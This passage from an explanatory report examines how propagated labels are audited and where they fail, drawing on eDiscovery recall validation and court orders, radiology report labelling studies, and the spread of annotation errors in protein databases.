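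However, even a 4% error rate among rejected documents can matter a great deal. The Redgrave reviewers rejected more than five documents for each one they accepted, so these errors produced half as many misses as correct finds. The elusion estimate is reliable only if reviewers make very few such mistakes, and the elusion sample itself can't be used to check this.

Sampling the groups separately also makes good use of the expert's time. In the hypothetical case, 3,000 labels give a margin of error on recall of about 3 percentage points, or about 6 points in the version where 4% of rejections are wrong. Redgrave's 1,000 labels from the whole collection left a margin of about 12 points for the active-learning workflow, because so few of the sampled documents were responsive.

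According to Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the software's basic "Elusion Only" option samples the discard pile, while "Elusion with Recall" samples the entire project. The choice of option can therefore determine whether the test could reveal the reviewers' own mistakes.

### Keeping the auditor blind

Sampling every group is not enough if the reviewer knows which result would help their side. In an elusion sample, each document the reviewer marks as relevant lowers the recall their side must report.

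Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, saw how unreliable expert review can be in a lawsuit over the collapse of a large Irish insurer. The lawsuit involved more than 300 million documents. Experienced barristers reviewed test documents in ten broad categories. For a commercial technology-assisted review (TAR) tool, the pair of barristers who had done the original review and a different pair both carried out each elusion test.

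In one category, the original pair's test gave a recall of 89% and the other pair's 15%. In another, the two tests gave 98% and 100%, but only because the category was so vaguely defined that reviewers could justify rejecting almost everything in the sample.

For six categories, Harbison and colleagues also ran a broader test that counted mislabelled documents as well as unread ones. In five of the six, it gave lower recall than the original pair's elusion test. The largest gap was 59% against 91%. Using a different pair for the elusion test did not reliably help, since their figures were sometimes higher than the original pair's and sometimes lower. (Cormack and Grossman belonged to this team too, and their own CAL software was competing with the commercial tool.)

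The training labels had similar problems. Each barrister relabelled a tenth of a partner's documents, and agreement between partners ranged from 56% to 97% across the reviews. Some barristers also drifted from the written definition as the work went on. In one four-person review, a barrister marked every document in batch 35 as relevant, while the other three marked 3%, 25% and 59% of theirs. The shared documents helped the researchers notice this drift quickly but did not prevent it. Lawyers from the quality-assurance team disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

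Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, proposed two designs for a fairer test. Both collect blind judgments as part of the review instead of in a separate validation at the end. These judgments are independent of the process being tested, so neither TAR nor a complete manual review is scored against its own earlier labels.

Cormack and colleagues use these designs mainly to compare methods. A recall of 70% means little by itself, because it depends on who judged the sample. If the same blind judge finds 70% for one method and 55% for another, the difference is better evidence about the methods. A judge whose idea of relevance resembles one method's training labels will still favour that method, though. The hospital could choose between two propagation rules the same way. It would mix the answers each rule selects with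 a random sample from the rest, and hide from the specialist where each answer came from.

### What do courts require?

The most influential American protocol comes from the Broiler Chicken antitrust litigation. Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, required samples from the same three groups as in the hypothetical case: 500 documents marked responsive, 500 read and rejected, and 2,000 never read. A lawyer who knows the case labels all 3,000 in one mixed set, without being told where each document came from or how it was labelled before. Grossman, the court-appointed special master for such disputes, also signed the order.

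The protocol requires the same check for reviews done entirely by people as for those that use software. A fully manual review has no unread group, and the sample of rejected documents grows from 500 to 2,500.

Gilbert described a recall of 70–80% as "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of," an adequate review, and did not set a pass mark. The parties also have to consider what the missed documents contain, because a new and important document matters more than another copy of a known one. The side that produced the documents must hand over the expert's label for each sampled document, along with any missed documents that are not legally privileged. If the samples show that many important documents remain, the review continues. A target of 70–80% for a blind expert's sample is fairly demanding, since the archivist's second review would have had a recall of 75–89% against the first.

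The recall figure covers only the documents that remain after keyword searches and other filters, and Gilbert's protocol assumes that this collection is already adequate. The figure can therefore hide large losses from filtering. As the ACEDS article explains, if keywords keep 50% of the responsive documents and TAR finds 70% of those, the whole process has a recall of only 35%.

Other courts have followed the same approach. In the Peanut Farmers antitrust case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) opens with almost the same quality control requirement. In the Uber passenger sexual assault litigation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024) settled most of the disputes over electronic documents, and Cisneros (2024), in *Order Resolving Outstanding ESI Protocol Disputes*, addressed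 disputes that remained. According to ACEDS, the court rejected Uber's proposal to validate its review with an elusion sample alone and required the three samples used in Broiler Chicken.

The issue came up again in the Insulin Pricing litigation in April 2025. Express Scripts, a defendant, wanted to exclude documents that had gone through quality control from its validation sample. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025), Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh thought that excluding them could make the recall figures "opaque and potentially unreliable", and ordered Express Scripts to sample all the documents in the TAR process, as in Broiler Chicken.

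Singh accepted the company's commitment to aim for at least 70% recall and did not yet require it to disclose which group each sampled document came from. But for most of the review, the company had to train the model on all its reviewers' decisions. If it later wanted to train only on quality-checked labels, it had to notify the plaintiffs first and wait for a ruling if they objected. Grossman had warned in an expert opinion against "cherry-picking" training examples.

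The plaintiffs had also asked that the review pause for validation once consecutive batches contained 10% or fewer responsive documents. Singh declined to set a stopping point in advance. When a review meets such a rule depends heavily on the reviewer. In the Irish four-person review, one barrister would have met it by batch 34, but the barrister who drifted was still marking 86% of documents relevant in batch 47 and had only one batch as low as 10% by batch 52.

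Courts may be less willing to change a target late in a case. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked a court to raise the recall target for Uber's document review in a separate case from 75% to 85%. eDiscovery Today (2026) reports that Judge Hixson refused because the production deadline was 11 days away. But Hixson saw merit in the agency's other request, for a random sample of the training documents that Uber had marked unresponsive. Such a sample can expose mistakes that an elusion sample misses.

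*Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in the summer of 2026, reached the opposite result on disclosure. LinkedIn selected 204,444 documents with 25 keyword searches, then used Relativity aiR to decide which were responsive, while people checked samples from each category. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. But the plaintiffs had never challenged that use of AI, so Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler did not have to decide how accurate it was.

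The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the AI's work. Beeler refused on two independent grounds, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). First, the parties' existing agreement on electronic documents required LinkedIn to disclose that it was using TAR, and LinkedIn had done so. Second, the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in the documents they received, and the size of the collection alone did not count as one.

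The ruling puts the burden of proof on the side with less information. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the producing side has the data needed to measure elusion. The plaintiffs can't tell from the documents they receive how many relevant ones were missed, for the same reason that labels on selected cases can't put an upper limit on the number of positives in an excluded pool. They would have to look for signs of a gap, such as missing email threads or documents found elsewhere but not in LinkedIn's production.

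Beeler's decision doesn't bind other courts or contradict the earlier orders. Broiler Chicken and Insulin Pricing concerned what a validation protocol should contain, whereas the LinkedIn plaintiffs wanted figures that their agreement didn't entitle them to. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts their position with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, where the two sides had agreed on a protocol specifically for generative AI review. A party that wants an independent audit of propagated labels is therefore much better off negotiating it before the review begins.

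## What has clinical annotation shown?

Radiologists write a report on every X-ray they read, so a hospital's archive already holds an expert's opinion on most of its images. These opinions are in prose, but an image classifier needs labels. In work on chest X-rays, a program converts the reports into labels, and experts only correct or check the result.

### Rules and a thousand expert labels

In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) used a program to label 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, so nobody had to look at the images again. The program searched the Impression, the part of a report that sums up the main findings, for 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. It found mentions of these using a list of phrases that radiologists had compiled, then applied grammatical rules to class each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. A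 study was labelled positive for an observation if any mention of it was positive, and the label was left blank if the report never mentioned it.

The program ran some uncertainty rules first because a rule that treats "exclude" as a negation would misread "cannot exclude pneumothorax". On 1,000 reports labelled by two radiologists, its average F1 was 0.95 for detecting mentions, 0.90 for negations and 0.77 for uncertainty.

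The best way to treat the uncertain labels varied by observation. Counting them as positive rather than negative gave a better image classifier for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung (AUROC 0.858 against 0.811). For consolidation, where fluid fills part of the lung, it seemed to give a worse one (0.899 against 0.932), though this difference may be due to chance. Reports often say that a shadow could be either condition, and radiologists who looked at such images usually decided it was atelectasis.

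In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, first on the program's labels for about 190,000 reports and then on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists. They tested it on 687 reports from a different hospital, in Boston.

| Labeller | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.743 |
| Expert labels only, BERT frozen | 0.396 |
| Expert labels only, all of BERT trained | 0.705 |
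| Rule labels only | 0.755 |
| Rule labels, then expert labels | 0.775 |
| The same, with biomedical pretraining and reworded reports (CheXbert) | 0.798 |
| A second radiologist | 0.805 |

Training on expert labels as well as rule labels raised the score by two points over training on rule labels alone. Biomedical pretraining and rewording the expert-labelled reports, by translating them into German and back, together added about two more. The model trained only on rule labels did slightly better than the rules, though the difference was within the margin of error. It recognised misspellings such as "cariomegaly", which the rules missed.

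The 0.805 in the last row measures how well two radiologists agree about the same text, because one radiologist's labels served as the truth and the other's as the human benchmark. This limits what the test can show. CheXbert agreed with the first radiologist almost as well as the second did.

### What the report leaves out

A label can match the report and still be wrong about the image. Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, compared two sets of expert labels for 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labelled the images without the reports, and another had labelled the Impressions without the images. The comparison used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

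κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average across eight observations was only 0.31 to 0.43, depending on how one counts uncertain labels.

The panel saw an enlarged heart in 151 of the images, but the report reader had marked 101 of those studies negative. Intensive-care patients have many X-rays in a row, and radiologists often don't mention a large heart that hasn't changed. Conversely, the report reader marked fluid around the lungs in 65 studies where the panel saw none. The radiologists writing the reports often had earlier X-rays and could say that the fluid had decreased.

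Some of the disagreement came from the instructions. The report reader marked only the most specific observation. If a report described an enlarged heart, the reader marked that and left blank the broader category of an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the tissue around it). The image panel marked both categories.

Even a program that read reports perfectly would reproduce all of these differences. The better set of labels depends on the use. An image classifier should learn what is visible, but a search for patients with a known condition may do better with labels from the report, because its author knew the patient's history. The hospital with the chatbot would see similar differences if its specialist labelled summaries of conversations instead of the conversations.

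To predict image labels from reports, Jain and colleagues trained an image classifier on labels from one hospital's reports and ran it on another hospital's X-rays. They trained BERT to predict the classifier's output from the report text. To turn BERT's output into final labels, they fitted a logistic regression to the panel's labels for the 500 images, leaving out each image's own label when scoring it. Average F1 against the panel was 0.68 with this method, compared with 0.54 with the rules.

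Most of that gain did not require a new language model, because the same kind of regression reached 0.65 when applied directly to the rule labels. So a few hundred expert labels of the right kind corrected most of what could be corrected here. Nearly half of the total gain came from the one broad category that the instructions had left blank.

A classifier trained on report labels can still be good. Irvin and colleagues trained one that, on four of five observations, agreed with the image panel at least as well as the report labels did, even when every uncertain label was counted as correct. Omissions that vary between radiologists may partly average out in training.

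### Language models read the reports

Language models have since taken over much of the report labelling, with modest gains over CheXbert at best. Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, and tested it on the same 687 Boston reports. Its F1 score was 0.901, against 0.905 for CheXbert and 0.886 for the rules. The rules had scored 0.743 on these reports in 2020, presumably because the two studies averaged F1 differently, so these scores are comparable only within a study. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) followed CheXbert's method but replaced the rules with a large language model, whose labels were used to train a BERT labeller for 76 findings.

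Larger models are close to radiologists at reading text. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 18 abnormalities in 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. Measured against radiologists' labels for 100 random reports, average F1 was 93.8% for the collection's existing labels, 95.1% for GPT-5.4, and 96.0% for a majority vote of three language models. With 100 reports, differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

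The comparison was more useful for finding bad labels. GPT-5.4's labels differed from 3.6% of the existing ones, or nearly 16,000. About 5,000 of these differences were in one category, enlarged lymph nodes. Radiologists reviewed samples of the differences and sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 lymph node cases and 72 of 97 cases from the other categories. Some reports had mentioned only small lymph nodes, but the existing labels counted them as enlarged. A clearer definition would probably correct more of these labels than expert rulings on individual cases would.

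All of these scores measure agreement with a report, which can differ from what the image shows. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to extract findings from reports and a second model to sort them into 12 categories. Seventeen chest radiologists, three per image, then checked the suggested labels against the images without access to the reports. For 619 of 1,000 X-rays, the majority did not fully accept the suggestions.

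Individual labels may be more accurate than this result suggests, because one wrong label makes the whole set count as wrong. If errors in the 12 labels were independent, an accuracy of about 92% on each would produce the same result. The study also counted "agree mostly" as disagreement, and it chose X-rays to cover a range of difficulty.

A model can save expert time by labeling only the cases it is confident about. In Shetty, Goldman and Filkov's *RadAnnotate* (2026), a model labels 55–90% of reports, depending on the type of finding, and the rest go to experts. The automatic labels scored 0.86 to 0.92 against the reference. Experts never see the model's confident mistakes, so the automatically labeled reports need their own audit sample.

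### Whose reading counts?

These studies set their reference standards in quite different ways.

| Labels under test | What the experts saw | Whose label counted |
|---|---|---|
| Irvin and colleagues, report labels | Report | Two radiologists, after discussion |
| Irvin and colleagues, image classifier | Image | Majority of five radiologists |
| Smit and colleagues | Report | One radiologist |
| Yamagishi and colleagues | Report | A radiology fellow, with a senior radiologist's final review |
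| Wei and colleagues | Image and suggested labels | Majority of three radiologists |

A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, but it can make experts seem more consistent than they are. Wei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62 between each radiologist and the majority of three, which includes that radiologist's own vote. If three people answered yes or no by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, because a person is outvoted only when both of the others disagree with them, and each person's kappa with the majority would be 0.5.

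Airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, was the most common finding in the final set and had a kappa of 0.48. If radiologists marked it in about half the images, that is no better than coin tosses. Most other findings had a kappa of about 0.75 or more. Random answers would give a much lower kappa for rare findings, so the agreement on those is better than chance, though seeing the suggested labels first may have increased it.

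The final benchmark consists of 200 X-rays for which at least two radiologists fully accepted the model's suggestions. It therefore leaves out the cases where the model's labels failed, and a similar model may score better on it than on ordinary X-rays.

### Spreading a few labels through medical embeddings

Newer systems need fewer labels because they start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on medical images or text. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) tested linear probes on frozen embeddings of radiology reports. Macro-F1 was 0.48 with 100 labelled reports, 0.79 with 1,000 and 0.86 with the full training set. The base model, before specialised training, scored 0.41, 0.75 and 0.84. Specialised training helped most when labels were scarce, but going from 100 labels to 1,000 helped far more. In 2020, a frozen BERT with 1,000 expert-labelled reports had reached at most 0.40. The tests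 differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that embeddings have improved a great deal.

In pathology, the choice of embedding can matter more than the number of labels. In *CytoFormer* (2026), an active learning system extended labels for individual cells using embeddings from several foundation models, with the same classifier on each. With CytoFormer's own embedding, the system reached most of its final F1 within about 200 labels. With the other embeddings, F1 levelled off much lower, even with the largest label budget. The system also mislabelled cancerous cells as normal tissue when using them, which suggests that these embeddings did not separate the two clearly enough for labels to help.

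The developers ran that comparison themselves. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* warns of a high potential for bias when groups test their models on tasks they chose themselves.

*Similarity-guided swarm of models* spreads the annotations on 10 microscope slides to 200 others by matching each new slide to the most similar annotated one. This could save more than 1,000 hours of pathologists' time, since detailed annotation can take five to eight hours per slide. Annotating the first 10 slides takes up to 80 hours. *SemiSAM-O1* (2026) also uses similar images, but to correct labels that a model has already assigned. It relabels each uncertain image by a weighted vote of the most similar images that the model is confident about. Experts have not checked most of the labels used in these votes, so a confident mistake can spread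 to other images.

It is doubtful that chest X-rays close together in a model's learned features are also the ones a radiologist would consider similar. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public models. On average, two models shared fewer than one of an X-ray's ten nearest neighbours. This limited agreement depended more on the X-ray's source collection and angle than on its findings. Two radiologists chose which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third, and no model matched their choices significantly better than chance.

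Copying a label from the nearest X-ray therefore looks risky, because a different model would usually pick a different neighbour. Probes hold up better when the model changes. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fitted a linear map between two models' embeddings using 4,096 unlabelled X-rays, and probes for 14 findings kept 98.7% of their AUROC when moved from one model to the other. The models apparently share the directions that matter for diagnosis but differ in everything else that determines distance. A hospital that replaces its foundation model may not need new expert labels for training, though it would still need some for an audit.

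Results at new hospitals are mixed. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) reports similar AUROCs at the hospital that supplied the training labels and at others, without local adjustment. But *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten public pathology models and found that they were not robust to differences between centres. Slides from different laboratories can differ in staining and scanning, and a probe trained at one centre may pick up those differences as confounds. A seed set should therefore include cases from every site where the labels will be used.

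### Which old labels deserve a second look?

Experts can also correct existing labels. A program had extracted labels from reports for a collection of X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and radiologists later reread some of the X-rays. Of 808 labelled as pneumonia, they saw a pneumonia-like opacity in only 367, or 45%.

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank labels for rereading. They train a classifier on the faulty labels and give each image the score

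−log p(label) − H, where H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, of the classifier's prediction.

The first term is large when the classifier gives the existing label a low probability. Subtracting the entropy moves ambiguous images down the list, because several experts may have to read such an image before a majority agrees on a label.

Suppose three images are all labelled "no pneumonia", and the classifier's probabilities of pneumonia are 95%, 60% and 5%. With natural logarithms, their scores are 2.8, 0.2 and −0.1. The first image has the highest score and is probably mislabelled, so an expert should reread it. Uncertainty sampling would choose the second image, because its probability is closest to 50%.

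Bernhardt and colleagues tested the ranking on 26,684 chest X-rays, about 12.6% of them mislabelled. Reaching 90% correct labels took a third as many new readings with the ranking as in random order. If readers made no mistakes, correcting the roughly 700 labels needed would take about 2,000 readings instead of 6,000. The readings were simulated from earlier radiologists' labels, so the study did not measure how much time the ranking would save. The researchers left the entropy term out of this test because it made little difference with only two classes.

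Cleaning the test labels can matter more than cleaning the training labels. In an experiment on everyday photographs, 40% of the test labels were wrong, and the worse of two classifiers scored higher, with 46.5% accuracy against 45.9%. On correct labels, it scored 65.8% and the better one scored 69.9%. Relabelling the most suspect 10% of the images put the better one ahead, but only by 0.07 percentage points.

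The ranking misses errors that are consistent. If a classifier has learned from thousands of reports to ignore large hearts in intensive care patients, it will not flag the missing labels.

Other groups have adapted the method. *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (2024) sets aside the labels that are probably correct, then sends the most useful of the others to an expert. *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (2026) uses pathologists' labels on a random subset of microscope images to train a model that corrects crowdworkers' labels on the rest. *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos* selects the 24,997 video frames with the highest classification error for manual correction.

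### Untreated patients behind a good average

Correct labels can still hide a dangerous failure if they are too coarse. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, using pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make the lung collapse. The condition can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, commonly with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray.

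An existing classifier for the NIH collection had an AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was present, and 80% had one. The classifier had partly learned to detect the treatment, so its AUROC was 0.94 and its precision 90% for cases with a drain, compared with 0.77 and 60% for cases without.

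Suppose a similar classifier finds 95% of treated cases and 50% of untreated ones. Among 1,000 cases, 800 of them treated, it would find 860, so its overall recall would be 86%. But 100 of the 140 cases it missed would be patients who still need treatment, which is half of all such patients.

Propagation can fail in the same way. Four-fifths of the positives in a random seed set would show a drain, so a direction fitted to them would partly point towards drains. Untreated cases would score lower and end up in the excluded pool more often. A random audit might not reveal this either, because only about ten of every 50 pneumothorax cases in it would be untreated.

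Coarse labels can also be less accurate for some kinds of cases than for others. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the label "abnormal" was applied to 92% of fractures but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave out findings that matter little for the particular patient, much as they leave out enlarged hearts in intensive care patients.

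They describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set, which works only for subgroups they think of. Experts can also read through the model's mistakes and may notice a pattern, as happened with the drains. Or an algorithm can cluster the cases by the model's internal features and look for clusters with many errors. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 17% of the cases in a high-error cluster and 84% of the cases in a low-error cluster. On the bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known subgroups.

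*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why clustering can fail. Training teaches a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If that variation causes errors, the embedding may not show it. Hospital records don't always help. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the fields most readily available to developers often don't match the groups in which a model fails. The drains were one example, since nobody had labeled them until a radiologist went back to the images.

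## What has scientific annotation shown?

Biologists have copied labels between similar proteins for about 30 years, long enough to show what happens when copied labels are copied again. Sequencing identifies new proteins far faster than painstaking experiments can determine what they do. De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, cite estimates that between 0.5% and 15% of the proteins in UniProtKB, the most widely used database of protein functions, are linked to experimental data. Computer programs supplied most of the other labels.

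### Copying from the most similar protein

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A search program such as BLAST compares a new protein's string with those in a database and scores the matches. The simplest labelling pipelines then copy the best match's label to the new protein. This is nearest-neighbour propagation, with sequence similarity in place of similarity between embeddings.

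Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, are usually labeled with an EC number, which has four parts that run from a broad class of reaction down to a specific one. *A Two-Stage ESM-Based Machine Learning Pipeline* points out that even a full EC number can be coarse, since enzymes that share one may differ in which substances they act on most readily or in their role in the cell.

*Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (2005) distinguishes two sources of error. A pipeline may copy a correct label to a protein with a different function, or it may copy a label that was already wrong. The first error often involves paralogs, which are related proteins that arose when a gene was duplicated and the copies diverged. A few changed amino acids can alter the reaction a protein catalyzes while leaving its sequence nearly the same. Similarly,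 changing the dose in a medical answer barely changes the answer's embedding.

Copying labels works very well in good conditions. The 2005 study hid the label of each of 28,088 enzymes in turn and copied one from the best match among the rest. It found that 0.45% of the copied EC numbers were wrong. But the study treated all the existing labels as correct, and every enzyme belonged to a class with at least ten members.

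The study also tested a method that gives each label a probability. The method compares a new enzyme's similarity scores for all the EC classes with those of other enzymes, finds the ten closest matches, and counts how many belong to each class. All ten agreed for 96% of the enzymes, and 0.20% of those labels were wrong, half the error rate of copying the best match's label at the same coverage. Where seven of the ten agreed, 24% of the labels were wrong. A database that stored these probabilities could block doubtful labels from being copied further.

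### How copied errors accumulate

In most databases, new labels can serve as sources for later ones, so an error can be copied from one label to the next. Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005) describe the resulting "chains of misannotation" in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*. They extended a 2002 probabilistic model by Gilks and others, in which errors spread through a database as it grows.

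A simplified calculation shows why this is serious. Suppose a database starts with N₀ correct labels, and each new protein takes its label from an existing entry chosen at random. Each act of copying has a chance c of introducing an error. If a share e of the existing labels is wrong, the new label is wrong with probability

e + (1 − e)c.

The first term is the inherited errors and the second the new ones. The sum is always larger than e, so every addition tends to raise the error rate. Once the database has N entries, the expected share of correct labels is about

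(N₀/N)^c.

If each copying step is 90% accurate (c = 10%), only half the labels are right once the database has grown a thousandfold. The average label is then about seven copies away from an experiment.

Adding a few experiments doesn't help much. If 1% of the new entries come from experiments and are correct, about 48% of all labels are still wrong after the same growth. Copying only from experimental entries would hold the error rate at about 10% no matter how large the database grew, but proteins without a close relative that had been studied experimentally would get no label, or a less reliable one.

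Real pipelines copy from similar entries instead of random ones, so errors should build up in some protein families and not in others. The same arithmetic applies to the hospital if it adds each month's propagated labels to the next month's seed set.

### How many database labels are wrong?

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) checked 7,255 labels in four databases. They chose 37 enzyme families, all well studied in experiments, from six superfamilies (groups of related families that catalyse different reactions). A label passed if the protein's sequence matched the known patterns of its superfamily and its family, contained the amino acids the reaction needs, and scored above a threshold set for that family.

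Three of the databases relied mostly on automatic labels. The table shows the average share of wrong labels in the three superfamilies for which Schnoes and colleagues give exact figures in their text.

| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |

In a fourth superfamily, haloacid dehalogenase, the average error rate was over 60%. Swiss-Prot, where curators check labels by hand against published evidence, had error rates at or near 0% in four of the six superfamilies and 4% for terpene cyclases, although a few of its families had high error rates. Part of the contrast arises because Swiss-Prot favours the proteins that scientists have studied most.

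Almost none of the sequences submitted to GenBank NR in 1993 were mislabelled, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. After an early mislabelled sequence entered the database, similar sequences with the same wrong label often followed in later years. One protein labelled "mandelate racemase" was almost certainly a different enzyme, and 11 very similar sequences carried the same label. This pattern fits the copying of labels, though the records don't show who copied what.

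About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were overpredictions, meaning labels more specific than the evidence allowed. Schnoes and colleagues therefore recommend labels no more specific than the evidence supports. A protein that clearly belongs to a superfamily but can't be assigned to a particular family would get only the superfamily's label. Similarly, the hospital would propagate "needs a specialist" when the representation can't separate an overdose from a drug interaction.

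The verdicts came mostly from computation, but published experiments contradicted only six of the 1,155 verdicts of misannotation, and new tests of 27 proteins matched the protocol's classification in 26 cases. The misannotation rates don't apply to proteins in general, because Schnoes and colleagues picked superfamilies in which it is unusually hard to copy annotations correctly.

*Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* tested 122 representative proteins from another class, EC 1.1.3.15, in the laboratory. Many lacked the predicted activity, and the researchers confirmed four other activities among them. From sequence similarity and protein structure, they inferred that an even higher share of this class, at least 78%, may have the wrong label.

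### Why corrections rarely spread

A harmless typing error shows how labels spread between database entries. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* found 99 protein entries described as "Putaitve" instead of "Putative". Sixty-two of them fell into eight families of similar sequences, which suggests automatic copying. Curators later corrected many of the early entries, but *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) still found the misspelling in 83 GenBank records and in 46 records in RefSeq, a more carefully maintained collection.

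Wrong function labels are harder to spot than misspellings. GenBank is an archive, so only the scientists who submitted a record can correct its label. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the labels they had judged wrong, submitters had corrected three.

A correction to a label can be carried over to its copies only if each copy's source is recorded. Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found that 73% contained structured information about where their labels came from. About 10% of those records cited a source that had since been removed or merged with another. This probably underestimates the outdated links, because it doesn't count sources whose labels had changed. Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, tried to reconstruct missing origins in UniProtKB by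 tracing sentences that recur across entries.

Even when a label's origin wasn't recorded, researchers can measure how far the label is from experimental evidence. Goudey and colleagues compared 10.6 million bacterial enzymes with experimentally verified enzymes that had the same EC number. For 19% of them, about two million, the closest verified enzyme matched at fewer than 35% of sequence positions. Those labels may be correct, but they are worth rechecking before anyone copies them to other enzymes.

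Language models can also repeat old annotation errors. *Knowledge before Reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which experiments had corrected an enzyme's label, but its relatives in the database still had outdated or wrong ones. A model that was given the search results copied the top match and got the EC number wrong. A version that ran its own searches was also wrong, but its confidence was only 0.47, which would at least have warned a reader.

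### Checking 453 predictions by hand

Machine-learned predictors are supposed to do better than copying, especially for proteins unlike any that are well understood. *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (2023) introduced DeepECtransformer, a neural network that predicts EC numbers from sequences. It predicted EC numbers for 464 unlabelled *E. coli* genes, and the researchers confirmed three of these predictions in the laboratory.

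De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues then checked 453 of the predictions one by one, using protein and pathway databases and searches of the published literature.

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProtKB | 136 |
| Correct, but vaguer than the existing label | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProtKB | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted: a common EC number repeated on unrelated proteins | 126 |
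| Contradicted: the function of a paralog | 42 |
| Contradicted: other evidence | 77 |

The first row includes 121 proteins for which UniProtKB lists exactly the predicted EC number, and 87% of those EC numbers were already in the version that supplied the training data. Of the 290 predictions outside the first two rows, the experts confirmed three and rejected 245.

Much of the knowledge that exposed the errors concerned the organism rather than the protein sequence. The network labelled one protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, but *E. coli* doesn't make mycothiol and lacks the other enzymes needed for it. It labelled another protein as performing a reaction that a known gene already accounts for. When researchers disable that gene, the reaction stops, so the second protein can't be doing the same job.

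The repeated numbers suggest that the network assigned common labels when the sequence provided little information about function. It classified 12 proteins as histidine kinases although none resembled that family, and experiments had already established other functions for eight of them. The hospital could look for the same sign without using expert time by checking whether one propagated label appears on clusters that have nothing else in common.

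Of the three predictions confirmed in the laboratory, De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accepted one, considered another uncertain and rejected the third, which concerned the protein YciO. YciO performed the predicted reaction in a test tube, but about 20,000 times more slowly than the enzyme known for it, and it does not do that job in living cells. An expert label can thus report a test result correctly and still be wrong about what the protein does in living cells.

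The sample consisted of proteins whose function was supposed to be unknown, so the 54% rejection rate is not the network's general error rate. The experts also saw each prediction before they looked for evidence. Still, propagation added almost nothing for these proteins, where it should be most useful.

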